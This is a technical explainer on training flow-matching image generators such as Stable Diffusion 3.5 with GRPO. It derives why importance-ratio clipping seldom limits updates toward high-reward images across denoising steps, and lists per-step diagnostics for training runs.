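# Why importance-ratio clipping fails across denoising steps when flow image generators are trained with GRPO, and how to correct it

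## How flow image generators are trained by reinforcement learning, and what clipping is for

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm for adjusting a generative model after its initial training. The model produces several outputs for the same prompt, a scoring program rates them, and an update makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. GRPO was first used on language models, and in May 2025 two groups applied it to flow-matching models, the family of image generators that includes Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) raised the accuracy with which Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium renders requested text from 59% to 92%. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to FLUX and to video generators. By March 2026, *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026)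 counted more than 200 papers on the subject.

Both methods use a safeguard called clipping, which comes from an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). Clipping is meant to limit how much a single batch of images can change the model. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *GRPO-Guard* that in flow models it often fails to limit changes that favor high-reward images. The failure comes from how these methods assign probabilities to the steps of image generation.

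### Flow matching

A flow-matching model turns random noise into an image in small steps. It usually works on a latent, a compressed array of numbers that a separate decoder converts into pixels at the end. Training takes the latent x_0 of a real image and a latent x_1 of pure Gaussian noise, and mixes them in a proportion set by a time t between 0 and 1:

x_t = (1 − t)x_0 + t·x_1

At t = 1 the mixture is pure noise and at t = 0 it is the finished image. The latent moves along this straight line at a constant velocity, x_1 − x_0. The network takes x_t, t and the prompt as input and learns to predict this velocity by minimizing the squared error. The lines between many pairs of image and noise pass through the same x_t, so the network learns an average velocity, v_θ(x_t, t), where θ stands for the network's weights.

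Generation runs the other way. The sampler draws noise at t = 1 and follows the predicted velocity back to t = 0. One denoising step, from time t to a cleaner time s with h = t − s, is

x_s = x_t − h·v_θ(x_t, t)

(Part of the literature puts noise at t = 0 and the image at t = 1, which flips signs in the formulas.)

Only the starting noise in this procedure is random, which causes problems for reinforcement learning. GRPO raises the probability of steps that led to good images, so each step needs a probability. A deterministic sampler gives all the probability to one next latent. If the weights change slightly, the step that the earlier version took has probability zero, so the two versions' probabilities can't be usefully compared. A density can be recovered by tracking how the flow stretches and squeezes space, but Liu and colleagues rejected this because it required too much computation.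 *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) describes much of the research on online training of flow models as a search for tractable ways around this problem. Exploration also suffers, because all the variety among images for one prompt has to come from the starting noise.

### Adding noise to the sampler

Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO solve this by adding fresh noise at every denoising step, which makes generation a sequence of random decisions. At each step, the state is the prompt, the time and the current latent, and the action is the next latent. The only reward comes when the image is finished.

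The noisy sampler should produce the same distribution of latents at each time t as the deterministic one, so that the added noise does not degrade the pretrained model's output. If p_t is the density of latents at time t, the deterministic flow changes it at the rate −∇·(v·p_t). A random process with drift f and noise level σ_t changes it at the rate −∇·(f·p_t) + ½σ_t²·∇²p_t. Because ∇²p_t equals ∇·(p_t·∇log p_t), the two rates agree if f = v + ½σ_t²·∇log p_t. This drift applies when t increases, but the sampler runs with t decreasing. Reversing a random process subtracts σ_t²·∇log p_t from its drift, so the sampler's drift is v − ½σ_t²·∇log p_t.

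The remaining unknown is ∇log p_t, the direction in which latents become more probable. For the straight-line mixture it follows from the velocity: ∇log p_t = −[x_t + (1 − t)v]/t. Substituting this and taking a finite step gives the update formula, with v_θ short for v_θ(x_t, t):

x_s = x_t − h·[v_θ + (σ_t²/2t)·(x_t + (1 − t)v_θ)] + σ_t·√h·ε

Here ε is a fresh draw of standard Gaussian noise. The quantity x_t + (1 − t)v_θ is the network's estimate of the noise x_1 in the current mixture, so the extra term removes a little more of the old noise to offset the new noise being added. When σ_t = 0, the formula reduces to the deterministic step.

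The match with the original model is exact only for very small steps. With 40 steps, Liu and colleagues could see no difference between deterministic and noisy samples. With 10 steps, the colours drift and fine detail blurs. They still train on 10-step images, because comparing images from the same prompt still provides a training signal, and return to 40 steps after training. This cut training time more than fourfold without lowering the final reward.

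Given x_t, the only random quantity in the update is ε. The next latent therefore follows a Gaussian distribution whose mean μ_θ(x_t, t) is everything in the formula except the last term, and whose variance in each coordinate is σ_t²·h. The log-probability density of a step is

log p_θ(x_s | x_t) = −‖x_s − μ_θ(x_t, t)‖² / (2σ_t²·h) + constant

Updating the network's weights changes only the mean, because the variance follows a schedule that the trainer chooses in advance. *λ-Controlled GRPO* (Wang, Priye and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes this in its analysis, and the standard schedules satisfy the assumption.

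Flow-GRPO uses σ_t = a·√(t/(1 − t)) with a = 0.7, so the noise is strong early in generation and fades as the image forms. DanceGRPO keeps σ_t constant at 0.3. The two schedules differ most at the noisy end:

| Time t | σ_t in Flow-GRPO | σ_t in DanceGRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (early, high noise) | 2.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 (late, low noise) | 0.23 | 0.30 |

Flow-GRPO's noise formula grows without limit as t approaches 1, so an implementation must use a finite value for the first step. The overall noise level, set by a, also matters. At a = 0.1, Flow-GRPO explored too little and its reward climbed slowly. Raising a from 0.7 to 1.0 brought no further gain, and much larger values ruined the images and drove the reward to zero. Xue and colleagues similarly got weaker results at noise levels below 0.3 and sometimes grainy images above it.

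### From rewards to advantages

The raw reward of an image says little by itself, because some prompts are harder than others. GRPO compares each image with the others from the same prompt. If the model generates G images with rewards R_1 to R_G, the advantage of image i is

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose a prompt asks for a sign reading "OPEN TODAY", which has ten characters including the space, and the model draws four signs with one, three, five and seven errors. The text-rendering reward in Flow-GRPO is one minus the share of characters that would need editing, with a minimum of zero, so the signs score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, which gives advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The update will make the steps behind the first two signs more likely and those behind the last two less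 likely. If all four signs had the same reward, their advantages would all be zero and the group would provide no training signal.

Real groups are larger, with 24 images in Flow-GRPO and 12 in DanceGRPO. DanceGRPO also starts every image in a group from the same noise, because different starting noise made training unstable and degraded results in its video experiments.

Every denoising step of an image receives that image's advantage unchanged. This is crude because, as Liu and colleagues point out in their survey, early steps fix the layout of the picture and late steps refine its details.

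### The importance ratio and the clipped objective

In reinforcement learning a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, and here the policy is the noisy sampler with its current weights. Generating and scoring images takes a lot of computing, so trainers try to get more than one update out of each batch. After the first update, though, the current policy is no longer the one that made the images. The importance ratio corrects for the mismatch. For one denoising step of one image with prompt c, it is

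r = p_θ(x_s | x_t, c) / p_old(x_s | x_t, c)

where p_old belongs to the old policy, the version of the model that generated the batch. (The survey by Liu and colleagues prints the pretrained reference model in the denominator. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO both use the old policy.)

In a one-dimensional example, the noise added at a step has a standard deviation of 0.1, the old policy's mean is 0.50, and the sampled value is 0.60. If an update moves the mean to 0.51, closer to the sample, the sample's log-density rises by 0.095 and the ratio r is about 1.10. If the update moves the mean to 0.49 instead, r is about 0.90.

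The simplest objective would be the average of r·A over all images and steps. Where the advantage is positive, this quantity keeps growing as r grows, so repeated updates on one batch keep pushing in the same direction on the strength of the same few images. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, noted that this often produces destructively large changes to the policy. Their remedy was the clipped objective, which GRPO took over:

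min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

The clip function replaces any ratio above 1 + ε by 1 + ε and any ratio below 1 − ε by 1 − ε. (This ε is the clip range, a fixed number, and has nothing to do with the noise ε in the sampler.) Where the minimum picks the clipped term, the objective no longer depends on r, and the sample contributes no gradient. That happens in two of the six possible cases:

| | r below 1 − ε | r between the bounds | r above 1 + ε |
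|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | gradient kept | gradient kept | gradient zero |
| Negative advantage | gradient zero | gradient kept | gradient kept |

The best sign from the example has an advantage of +1.34. With ε = 0.2 and r = 1.3, the unclipped term is 1.74 and the clipped term is 1.61. The minimum is the clipped term, so the image contributes no gradient at this step. At r = 0.7, the terms are 0.94 and 1.07, so the minimum is the unclipped term and the gradient remains. The pattern reverses for the worst sign, which has an advantage of −1.34. Its gradient is zero at r = 0.7, where the terms are −0.94 and −1.07, but remains at r = 1.3.

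Clipping removes the gradient only where the policy has already moved far in the direction the reward favours, so that an update can still raise the probability of a good image that has become less likely. For images with positive advantage, only the upper bound therefore has any effect. If the ratio never exceeds 1 + ε, clipping never limits the updates for those images.

Clipping also does not strictly limit the ratio. It removes the incentive to push a ratio further out, but all samples share one set of weights, so gradients from other samples can still move that ratio past the bound.

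Small-scale experiments give good evidence that clipping helps in ordinary reinforcement learning. Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robot tasks, normalizing scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Training without clipping or a penalty averaged −0.39, a figure lowered by one task on which the policy ended up worse than it began. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best alternative, a penalty on divergence from the old policy, averaged 0.74. The policies were networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, far smaller than an image generator.

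Image trainers use far smaller clip ranges than language-model trainers. DanceGRPO sets ε to 0.0001, and GRPO-Guard uses the same value for its Flow-GRPO baseline. The ranges are this small mainly because the code averages the log-density over the latent's coordinates, although the correct calculation is a sum. Averaging keeps most ratios within about 0.001 of 1.

### When clipping can act

At the first update after sampling, the current policy and the old policy are the same network. Every ratio is therefore exactly 1, which is inside the clip range, so clipping does not change the gradient. Clipping can only have an effect from the second update onward, when the same batch is reused.

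The ratio can be used to test the code. According to Hugging Face's *Flow-GRPO* (2025), a copy of the instructions for the official implementation, the ratio should be exactly 1 in a run with one update per batch, and any other value means that sampling and training compute the probabilities differently. Rounding can also cause small departures from 1. The instructions therefore recommend the number format fp16 over the less precise bf16, and warn that rounding errors grow at low-noise steps.

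How much of the data clipping can affect depends on how the trainer divides the batch. In the worked example in verl-omni's *Flow-GRPO* (2026), the documentation of a training library, 32 prompts with 16 images each make a batch of 512. The trainer splits the batch into two halves and takes one gradient step on each. The policy has not yet changed when the trainer processes the first half, so those ratios are all 1 and clipping can affect only the second half. The official Flow-GRPO code also recommends two updates per batch. DanceGRPO makes four, so clipping can affect the last three. But DanceGRPO makes only one when training uses classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the influence of the prompt by combining predictions made with and without it. With only one update per batch, the clip range has no effect on the result.

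### Over-optimization and the KL penalty

The reward used in training is nearly always a stand-in for something broader. A text-rendering score, for example, counts correct letters, but users also want an attractive picture that fits the prompt. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish the proxy reward, which training optimizes, from a gold score, a set of quality measures that training does not use and that should be closer to what people want. Over-optimization, or reward hacking, occurs when the proxy reward rises while quality by other measures falls.

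GRPO-Guard reports an experiment in which Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was trained with Flow-GRPO to render text. After 480 training steps, the proxy reward had risen from 0.58 to 0.94, but the gold score had fallen from 1.00 to 0.88. The gold score is the average of three models that rate images, scaled so that the original generator scores 1.00. In the generated images, lettering took up more and more of the frame until the model produced correct text and little else, and the scenes lost their variety and detail.

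Flow-GRPO's own defence against this is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The penalty compares the current policy with the reference model, the pretrained generator before any reinforcement learning. For two Gaussians with the same variance the divergence at one step is simply

‖μ_θ − μ_ref‖² / (2σ_t²·h)

and the training objective subtracts this, multiplied by a coefficient β. With β = 0.04, Liu and colleagues reached a text accuracy of 0.92, against 0.93 without the penalty. The score from DeQA, a model that detects visual distortions, stayed at 4.06 with the penalty and dropped to 3.66 without it, from 4.07 for the original generator. So the penalty cost almost nothing in final accuracy, though it did make training slower.

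Xue and colleagues saw minimal differences when they left the penalty out, and DanceGRPO omits it by default. The disagreement probably stems from the choice of reward. DanceGRPO trained mostly on models of human preference, which overlap with the usual measures of image quality. When Flow-GRPO trained on PickScore, a preference model, quality scores also held up without the penalty, but different random seeds produced nearly identical images, a loss of diversity that did not lower those scores. In DanceGRPO, training FLUX on a single preference model gave images an unnatural, "oily" look, and accuracy on GenEval, a test of whether the right objects appear in the right places, fell from 0.66 to 0.56. Adding a second reward for the match between image and prompt raised GenEval accuracy to 0.69.

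The KL penalty and clipping are separate settings in training libraries. Both hold the policy near an earlier version of itself, but they use different versions. The penalty measures distance from the pretrained model, which stays the same for the whole run, so the pull grows as the policy drifts. Clipping measures distance from the old policy, which is replaced with every new batch. Many small updates can therefore move the policy far from the pretrained model without any ratio leaving the clip range.

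Even perfect clipping, then, would limit how fast the policy moves but not how far it eventually moves. Wang and colleagues argue more narrowly that clipping protects against over-optimization by stopping images that have already pushed the policy too hard within the current batch from pushing it further. For high-reward images, this protection exists only if their ratios actually rise above 1 + ε.

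## How the importance ratio is distributed at each denoising step

Each denoising step samples from a Gaussian whose variance is the same under the old and current policies, so the distribution of the importance ratio can be calculated exactly. It depends on a single number, the path variance λ, which measures how far the policy has moved at that step relative to the noise the sampler adds. As λ grows, the typical ratio falls further below 1 and the ratios spread more widely. Ratios fail to reach the upper bound, 1 + ε, mainly because training code averages the log-ratio over the latent's coordinates instead of summing it. Neither effect of a larger λ would alone keep them below that bound.

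### Deriving the log-ratio

For a fixed prompt and latent x_t, the old policy draws the next latent from a Gaussian with mean μ_old, and the current policy would draw it from a Gaussian with mean μ_θ. Both Gaussians have standard deviation w = σ_t·√h in each coordinate, and the displacement of the mean is d = μ_θ − μ_old. From here on, z denotes the sampler's noise and ε denotes only the clip range.

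The old policy generated the sample, so

x_s = μ_old + w·z

The constants in the two log-densities are equal and cancel. What remains is

log r = (‖x_s − μ_old‖² − ‖x_s − μ_θ‖²) / (2w²)

The sample differs from the old mean by wz and from the current mean by wz − d:

log r = (‖wz‖² − ‖wz − d‖²) / (2w²)

Expanding the second square gives ‖wz‖² − 2w(z·d) + ‖d‖², and the ‖wz‖² terms cancel:

log r = (z·d)/w − ‖d‖²/(2w²)

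The second term is fixed and always negative. The first is random. The coordinates of z are independent standard normal variables, so (z·d)/w is normal with mean zero and variance ‖d‖²/w². This variance is the path variance:

λ = ‖d‖²/w² = ‖μ_θ − μ_old‖² / (σ_t²·h)

The log-ratio is therefore normal with mean −λ/2 and variance λ. An equivalent form is easier to use:

log r = √λ·u − λ/2

Here u = (z·d)/‖d‖ is the component of the noise along the direction the policy moved, and is standard normal. Noise perpendicular to that direction does not affect the ratio.

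In the earlier one-dimensional example, λ = 0.01 and u = 1, so log r = 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.095, as before.

*GRPO-Guard* (Wang et al.) and *Flow-DPPO* (Ping, Zhou et al., 2026), which proposes replacing ratio clipping with a limit on divergence, derive the same log-ratio. *λ-Controlled GRPO* (Wang et al.) gave λ its name and stated the full distribution. *Flow-DPPO* expresses this distribution through the KL divergence between the two policies at that step, which equals λ/2, so the log-ratio has mean −KL and variance 2·KL.

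For small policy updates, the random term in the log-ratio is much larger than the fixed one. At λ = 0.01, the log-ratio has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a shift of only 0.005, so a single ratio is a poor measure of how far the policy has moved. The two terms are equal in size at λ = 4. Ping and colleagues describe them as being of the same order, which holds only when the policy has moved a long way.

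The derivation treats the displacement d as fixed before the sampler draws z. This is correct when the policy has trained only on other images, as when it reaches the second half of a split batch. If the trainer reuses the same images, the policy has already adjusted to their noise draws, and u may not be standard normal. The formula for log r still holds, but the probabilities become approximate.

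### The mean of the ratio and its median

In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang and colleagues report that the mean of the importance ratio falls below 1. For the true ratio this is impossible. Averaging over samples from the old policy weights each possible next latent by p_old, which cancels the denominator:

E[r] = ∫ p_old · (p_θ/p_old) dx_s = ∫ p_θ dx_s = 1

The paper's derivation finds that the mean of log r is −λ/2, but then draws a conclusion about the mean of r. Because log r is normal, r is lognormal, with a long right tail. Most ratios are somewhat below 1, and a smaller number of large ones keep the mean at 1. The median of r does fall, to exp(−λ/2), and its variance is exp(λ) − 1.

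The following values, calculated from these formulas, show what this means for clipping with ε = 0.2, a common setting in ordinary reinforcement learning:

| λ | Median ratio | Standard deviation | Share below 0.8 | Share above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| 0.04 | 0.980 | 0.20 | 15% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 0.951 | 0.32 | 29% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.607 | 1.31 | 61% | 25% |

For small updates, the true ratio crosses the upper bound more often than the lower one because the upper bound is closer to 1 on the logarithmic scale (log 1.2 is 0.18 and log 0.8 is −0.22). The left shift outweighs this difference only when λ exceeds about 0.04. Even at λ = 1, where the median has dropped to 0.607, a quarter of the samples lie above 1.2. So the left shift makes clipping lopsided at large λ, but it doesn't explain why ratios almost never reach the upper bound.

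For samples from the old policy, the mean of log r equals minus the KL divergence from the old policy to the current one, whatever the distributions are. Language models therefore have a negative shift too, although Wang and colleagues treat it as a difference between Gaussian steps and discrete tokens. A more important difference is that a token has a single log-probability, while a latent has tens of thousands of coordinates whose log-probabilities the code must combine into one number.

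### What averaging over coordinates does

Because training code commonly averages over the latent's D coordinates instead of summing, it stores the mean-reduced log-ratio,

log ρ = (log r)/D = (√λ·u − λ/2)/D

where ρ is the ratio that the code goes on to clip. In other words, ρ is the D-th root of the true ratio.

Dividing a variable by D divides its mean by D and its variance by D². The mean-reduced log-ratio therefore has mean −λ/(2D) and variance λ/D². In *λ-Controlled GRPO*, Wang and colleagues give these two quantities separate names:

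λ_center = λ/D, which sets the mean at −λ_center/2

λ_var = λ/D², which is the variance

For the summed log-ratio, a single λ sets both the mean and the variance. After averaging over the D dimensions, the term that sets the mean and the term that sets the variance differ by a factor of D, so a correction that uses one in place of the other will be wrong by a factor of tens of thousands.

The separation also changes the mean of the ratio. If a normal variable has mean m and variance V, its exponential has mean exp(m + V/2). For the true ratio the exponent is −λ/2 + λ/2 = 0, which gives a mean of 1. For the averaged version it is

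−λ/(2D) + λ/(2D²)

The negative term is now smaller by a factor of D and the positive term by a factor of D², so they no longer cancel. The mean of ρ is therefore below 1 whenever the policy has changed and the latent has more than one coordinate, and it is about exp(−λ/(2D)).

This resolves the contradiction. Wang and colleagues are right about the ratio that the code stores, although their formulas are for the true ratio. The narrow range of their ratios, within about 0.001 of 1, also points to averaging. If those were true ratios, the standard deviation √λ would be at most about 0.001, and the shift λ/2 would be less than a millionth, too small to see on a plot. A visible left shift in such a narrow distribution requires averaging, which shrinks the shift and the spread by the same factor.

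That proportion is √λ/2 both before and after averaging, so a noticeable shift in a plot of ρ means the true λ is large. *λ-Controlled GRPO* includes a small test model whose center term reached 0.0054 at the final denoising step. The latent had about 16,400 coordinates, so the true λ was roughly 89. The mean log-ratio was therefore 4.7 standard deviations below zero, and almost every ratio was less than 1, though by only about 0.003.

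At such values, the average of the true ratio over a batch would be close to zero, even though its expected value is exactly 1. The median is exp(−44), and the rare samples that raise the mean to 1 require a noise draw of nine standard deviations or more, which no real batch will contain.

A batch also mixes many prompts and latents, each with its own λ. The differences between their means add to the spread, as Wang and colleagues show:

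Var(log r) = mean of λ + ¼·Var(λ)

The extra term adds little when λ is small. If half the states have λ = 0.5 and half have λ = 1.5, the total variance is 1.06, compared with 1 without the extra term. If the two values are 50 and 150, the total is 725, of which only 100 comes from the noise. Averaging the log-ratio divides both terms by D². The variance of a batch can therefore be well above λ_var even when the formula for a single state is correct.

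### How λ changes from step to step

The network predicts a velocity, so the next question is how much a change in the predicted velocity moves the mean. Write Δv = v_θ − v_old for the change at a given latent. In the sampler's update formula the velocity appears twice, once in the deterministic step and once in the estimate of the old noise. Collecting both gives

d = −h·[1 + σ_t²·(1 − t)/(2t)]·Δv

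Squaring this and dividing by the variance of the added noise gives

λ = h·[1 + σ_t²·(1 − t)/(2t)]²·‖Δv‖²/σ_t²

Liu and colleagues use half of this expression for the KL penalty in Flow-GRPO, with the reference model in place of the old policy.

Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, σ_t² = a²·t/(1 − t), turns the bracket into the constant 1 + a²/2. The path variance becomes

λ = h·(1 + a²/2)²/a² · (1 − t)/t · ‖Δv‖²

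λ depends on time through the factor (1 − t)/t, which is 1/9 at t = 0.9 and 9 at t = 0.1. With equal step size and equal velocity change, λ is therefore 81 times larger at t = 0.1. The same change in the network's output moves the mean by the same amount at both times, but the sampler adds much less noise near the end of generation, so the movement is larger relative to the noise. The shift of the log-ratio grows 81-fold, and its standard deviation, which is proportional to √λ, grows ninefold.

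DanceGRPO keeps the noise level constant at η = 0.3, so the bracket no longer simplifies:

λ = h·[1 + η²·(1 − t)/(2t)]²·‖Δv‖²/η²

The two schedules give quite different patterns. The values below are for λ divided by h·‖Δv‖², with a = 0.7 in Flow-GRPO:

| Time t | Flow-GRPO | DanceGRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 11.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 12.1 |
| 0.1 | 28.5 | 21.9 |
| 0.02 | 155 | 114 |

Under constant noise, λ only doubles between t = 0.9 and t = 0.1. It rises steeply below t = 0.1, because the correction for old noise is divided by t and starts to dominate the update. So a clip range that suits one step of DanceGRPO should suit most of the others, except the last few. In Flow-GRPO, λ varies across steps throughout generation.

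Step size also matters, and real samplers rarely use equal steps. Many warp the time grid to spend more steps at high noise. Suppose a sampler starts with ten equal steps and maps each time t to 3t/(1 + 2t). The second step then begins at t = 0.96 and covers 0.04, while the last begins at t = 0.25 and covers 0.25. If the velocity changes by the same amount at both steps, Flow-GRPO's λ is about 490 times larger at the last step than at the second, compared with 81 times larger on the unwarped grid.

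Step size also limits how large λ can become. A sampler moving towards t = 0 can't take a step longer than the time remaining, so h is at most t. Under Flow-GRPO's schedule, this keeps h·(1 − t)/t below 1, so λ stays finite if the velocity change is bounded. *λ-Controlled GRPO* (Wang et al.) warns that λ diverges under this schedule as t approaches 0 unless the policy's change shrinks at the same time, which is true for a fixed step size. Under DanceGRPO, λ grows roughly as 1/t even with this limit on h, if the last step starts at a very small t and goes all the way to 0.

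These comparisons all assume that the velocity changes by the same amount at every step. This need not hold for a trained network, because all the steps share one set of weights and an update may affect some steps much more than others. The schedule determines how sensitive the ratio is to a velocity change at each step, but the actual λ also depends on what the network has learned.

### A disagreement about the drift

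The constant in Flow-GRPO's formula is 1 + a²/2 in Flow-GRPO, GRPO-Guard and Flow-DPPO, but 1 − a²/2 in *λ-Controlled GRPO*. At a = 0.7, the values are 1.245 and 0.755. Since λ depends on the square of this constant, the choice changes λ by a factor of 2.7.

The difference comes from the direction of time. Wang and colleagues use the drift for a process that runs from image to noise, which adds the term ½σ_t²·∇log p_t. A sampler running from noise to image has to subtract it, as the Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO papers do. Since ∇log p_t contains the velocity with a minus sign, adding the term gives 1 − a²/2 and subtracting it gives 1 + a²/2.

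A simple case confirms that image generation needs the plus sign. Suppose every training image is the single number 0. The latent at time t is then t·x_1, its variance is t², and the correct velocity is x_t/t. Start at t = 0.5, where the variance is 0.25, and take a step of h = 0.01 with σ_t = 0.7. The variance afterwards should be 0.49² = 0.2401. Applying the update formula gives:

| Drift used for the noise-to-image step | Variance after the step |
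|---|---|
| Plus sign, as in Flow-GRPO | 0.2402 |
| Minus sign, as in *λ-Controlled GRPO* | 0.2498 |

The factor for a noise-to-image sampler is 1 + a²/2, because the plus sign gives the correct result up to the small error of a finite step. A minus sign would leave the latent almost as noisy as before, since the update would remove too little old noise to offset the noise it adds.

The error has limited consequences. Under Flow-GRPO's schedule, the factor is the same at every time, so the 81-fold difference remains. The error also doesn't affect the distribution of the log-ratio, which depends only on the two means and the shared variance. The main method in *λ-Controlled GRPO* estimates λ directly from the means the sampler computes. The velocity formula appears only in an appendix on alternative estimators, with a warning to use the sampler's own time convention and drift.

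Computing λ from velocities requires the plus sign, especially when the noise is constant. For DanceGRPO, a minus sign would make the bracket zero at t ≈ 0.043, which would imply that the policy could change there without affecting the ratio.

The sign convention for the time step also varies between sources. Ping and colleagues define the time step as positive but write the update with a plus sign in front of the whole drift, which would move the latent away from the image. Their formula for the divergence is still correct because squaring the displacement removes the overall sign. In verl-omni's implementation of the method by Wang and colleagues, the time step is negative, so the code takes the square root of −dt.

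### How unlikely it is to reach the upper bound

These formulas make it possible to calculate how extreme a noise draw must be before clipping can limit an update towards a high-reward image. With averaging, the ratio exceeds the upper bound when

(√λ·u − λ/2)/D > log(1 + ε)

For a small clip range log(1 + ε) is very close to ε. Rearranging gives

u > √λ/2 + εD/√λ

The two terms on the right pull in opposite directions. A small displacement makes the second term large, because the ratio has barely moved. A large displacement makes the first term large, because the left shift grows faster than the spread. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at λ = 2εD, and its value there is

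u > √(2εD)

No displacement of the policy, however large or small, can bring the required draw below this number.

Flow-GRPO trains Stable Diffusion 3.5 on images of 512 by 512 pixels. The latent has 64 by 64 positions with 16 channels each, so D = 65,536. With ε = 0.0001, the minimum draw is √13.1, or about 3.6 standard deviations. A standard normal variable exceeds this about once in 7,000 draws, even in the best case, when λ is near 13. At 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, D is four times larger, so the minimum draw doubles to about 7.2 standard deviations.

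The clip range is so hard to reach because it is very wide in terms of the true ratio r. Since ρ is the D-th root of r, and D is 65,536, a bound of 1.0001 on ρ is a bound of 1.0001^65,536 on r, or about 700. A sampled step can therefore become about 700 times more probable before it is clipped.

With a summed log-ratio and ε = 0.2, however, the minimum draw is √(2·log 1.2), or about 0.6, which a standard normal variable exceeds 27% of the time. So the upper bound can work with a Gaussian policy if the clip range fits the scale of the log-ratio.

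The lower bound behaves differently because the left shift carries ratios towards it. At λ = 13.1, where the chance of crossing the upper bound is highest, half of all samples lie below 1 − ε. The effect of the noise schedule comes on top of this. Suppose that λ is 4 at t = 0.5 and that the step size and the velocity change are the same throughout. Flow-GRPO's schedule, with D = 65,536 and ε = 0.0001, then gives:

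| Time t | λ | Draw needed to exceed 1 + ε | Share above 1 + ε | Share below 1 − ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 10.2 | practically none | practically none |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4.3 | about 1 in 100,000 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 36 | 4.1 | about 1 in 46,000 | 97% |

Clipping does nothing at high noise, but at low noise it removes the gradient from nearly every low-reward image and from almost no high-reward one. No single ε fixes both problems, because a range narrow enough to clip ratios at t = 0.9 would put even more of the ratios at t = 0.1 below the lower bound.

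The probabilities in this table cover all samples from the old policy. High-reward images may have somewhat higher ratios, because training moves the policy towards the noise draws that produced them. This is most likely when the trainer reuses the same images several times. The effect could be large with 65,536 coordinates, since u would be about 256 for an image if the policy moved exactly in the direction of its noise. But one network is trained on many images, so the movement is spread among them. Wang and colleagues measured an upper clip fraction of zero in Flow-GRPO, which suggests that the alignment with any single image is too weak to matter.

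## How to tell that clipping has failed in a training run

A single clip fraction for the whole batch can hide the failure. Suppose 97% of the ratios lie below 1 − ε at the last of eight denoising steps, and every ratio at the other seven lies inside the clip range. The average is 12%, which looks normal, but clipping has no effect at seven steps and limits only low-reward images at the eighth. It is therefore more useful to log the clip fraction separately for each denoising step, each bound, and each sign of the advantage.

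### What to log at each denoising step

The first update on each batch needs its own log entry, because its ratios should all be exactly 1 and would dilute the statistics of later updates. With two updates per batch, the average clip fraction would be half that of the second update.

From the second update onward, the quantities below show whether clipping works. The thresholds for the log-ratio, λ and the effective sample size are rules of thumb derived from the log-ratio formulas at λ = 1.

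| Quantity at one denoising step | Healthy | Failing |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the log-ratio | Within half a standard deviation of zero | Several standard deviations below zero |
| Variance of the log-ratio | Similar at every step | Many times larger at some steps |
| Share of positive-advantage samples above 1 + ε | Above zero once the policy has moved | Zero although λ is large |
| Share of negative-advantage samples below 1 − ε | Close to the share above | Near zero at high noise, near 100% at low noise |
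| Path variance λ | Below about 1 | In the tens |
| Effective sample size, from summed log-ratios | Above about a third of the batch | One sample dominates |
| Gradient size | Within a factor of two or three across steps | About 20 times larger at some steps |

The figures for gradient size come from *GRPO-Guard*, where Wang and colleagues measured a 20-fold variation in Flow-GRPO and about 2.5-fold after their correction.

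The path variance requires only the two policies' means, which the training loop already computes. Code often averages the squared differences over the latent's coordinates instead of summing them, as the verl-omni version of the method by Wang and colleagues does. Multiplying that average by the number of coordinates, D, gives the sum. The stored log-ratios give a second, noisier estimate, because minus twice their mean should equal λ/D.

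An upper clip fraction of zero is a warning sign only when λ is large. If the policy has barely moved, clipping has nothing to limit, so the fraction should be zero.

Effective sample size is the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative as the reweighted batch. For n ratios r, it is (Σr)²/Σr². With the true ratio, a large batch has an effective sample size of about n·exp(−λ), which is 95% of n at λ = 0.05, 37% at λ = 1 and 5% at λ = 3. The mean-reduced ratio stays so close to 1 that its effective sample size is near 100% of n even when the policy has moved a long way. Because it is so close to 1, this ratio also hardly corrects for the age of the images, so an update weights a stale batch almost as if it were fresh.

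### Clip fractions on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium

Wang and colleagues recorded the clip fractions of Flow-GRPO at each denoising step while training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with ε = 0.0001. The upper clip fraction stayed at zero at every step. Many ratios fell below the lower bound, but only at step 8, the last step they trained. With their correction, the upper and lower clip fractions were roughly equal and steady across steps.

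The formulas predict this pattern for Flow-GRPO's noise schedule. The measurements count the ratios beyond each bound separately, but they don't distinguish positive from negative advantages. This doesn't matter for the upper bound, because if no ratio exceeds it, no high-reward image loses its gradient. For the lower bound, the count overstates how many gradients clipping removes, because high-reward images with ratios below 1 − ε keep theirs. If half the images have negative advantages, a lower clip fraction of 97% means that clipping removes only about half of the gradients.

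If the four signs from the earlier example, with advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, all have ratios below 1 − ε at step 8, clipping removes the two worst signs from the update and keeps the two best. The remaining advantages add up to +1.79 instead of zero. The update still makes the good signs more likely, but nothing at this step makes the bad ones less likely. At the earlier steps, all four signs contribute however far the policy has moved.

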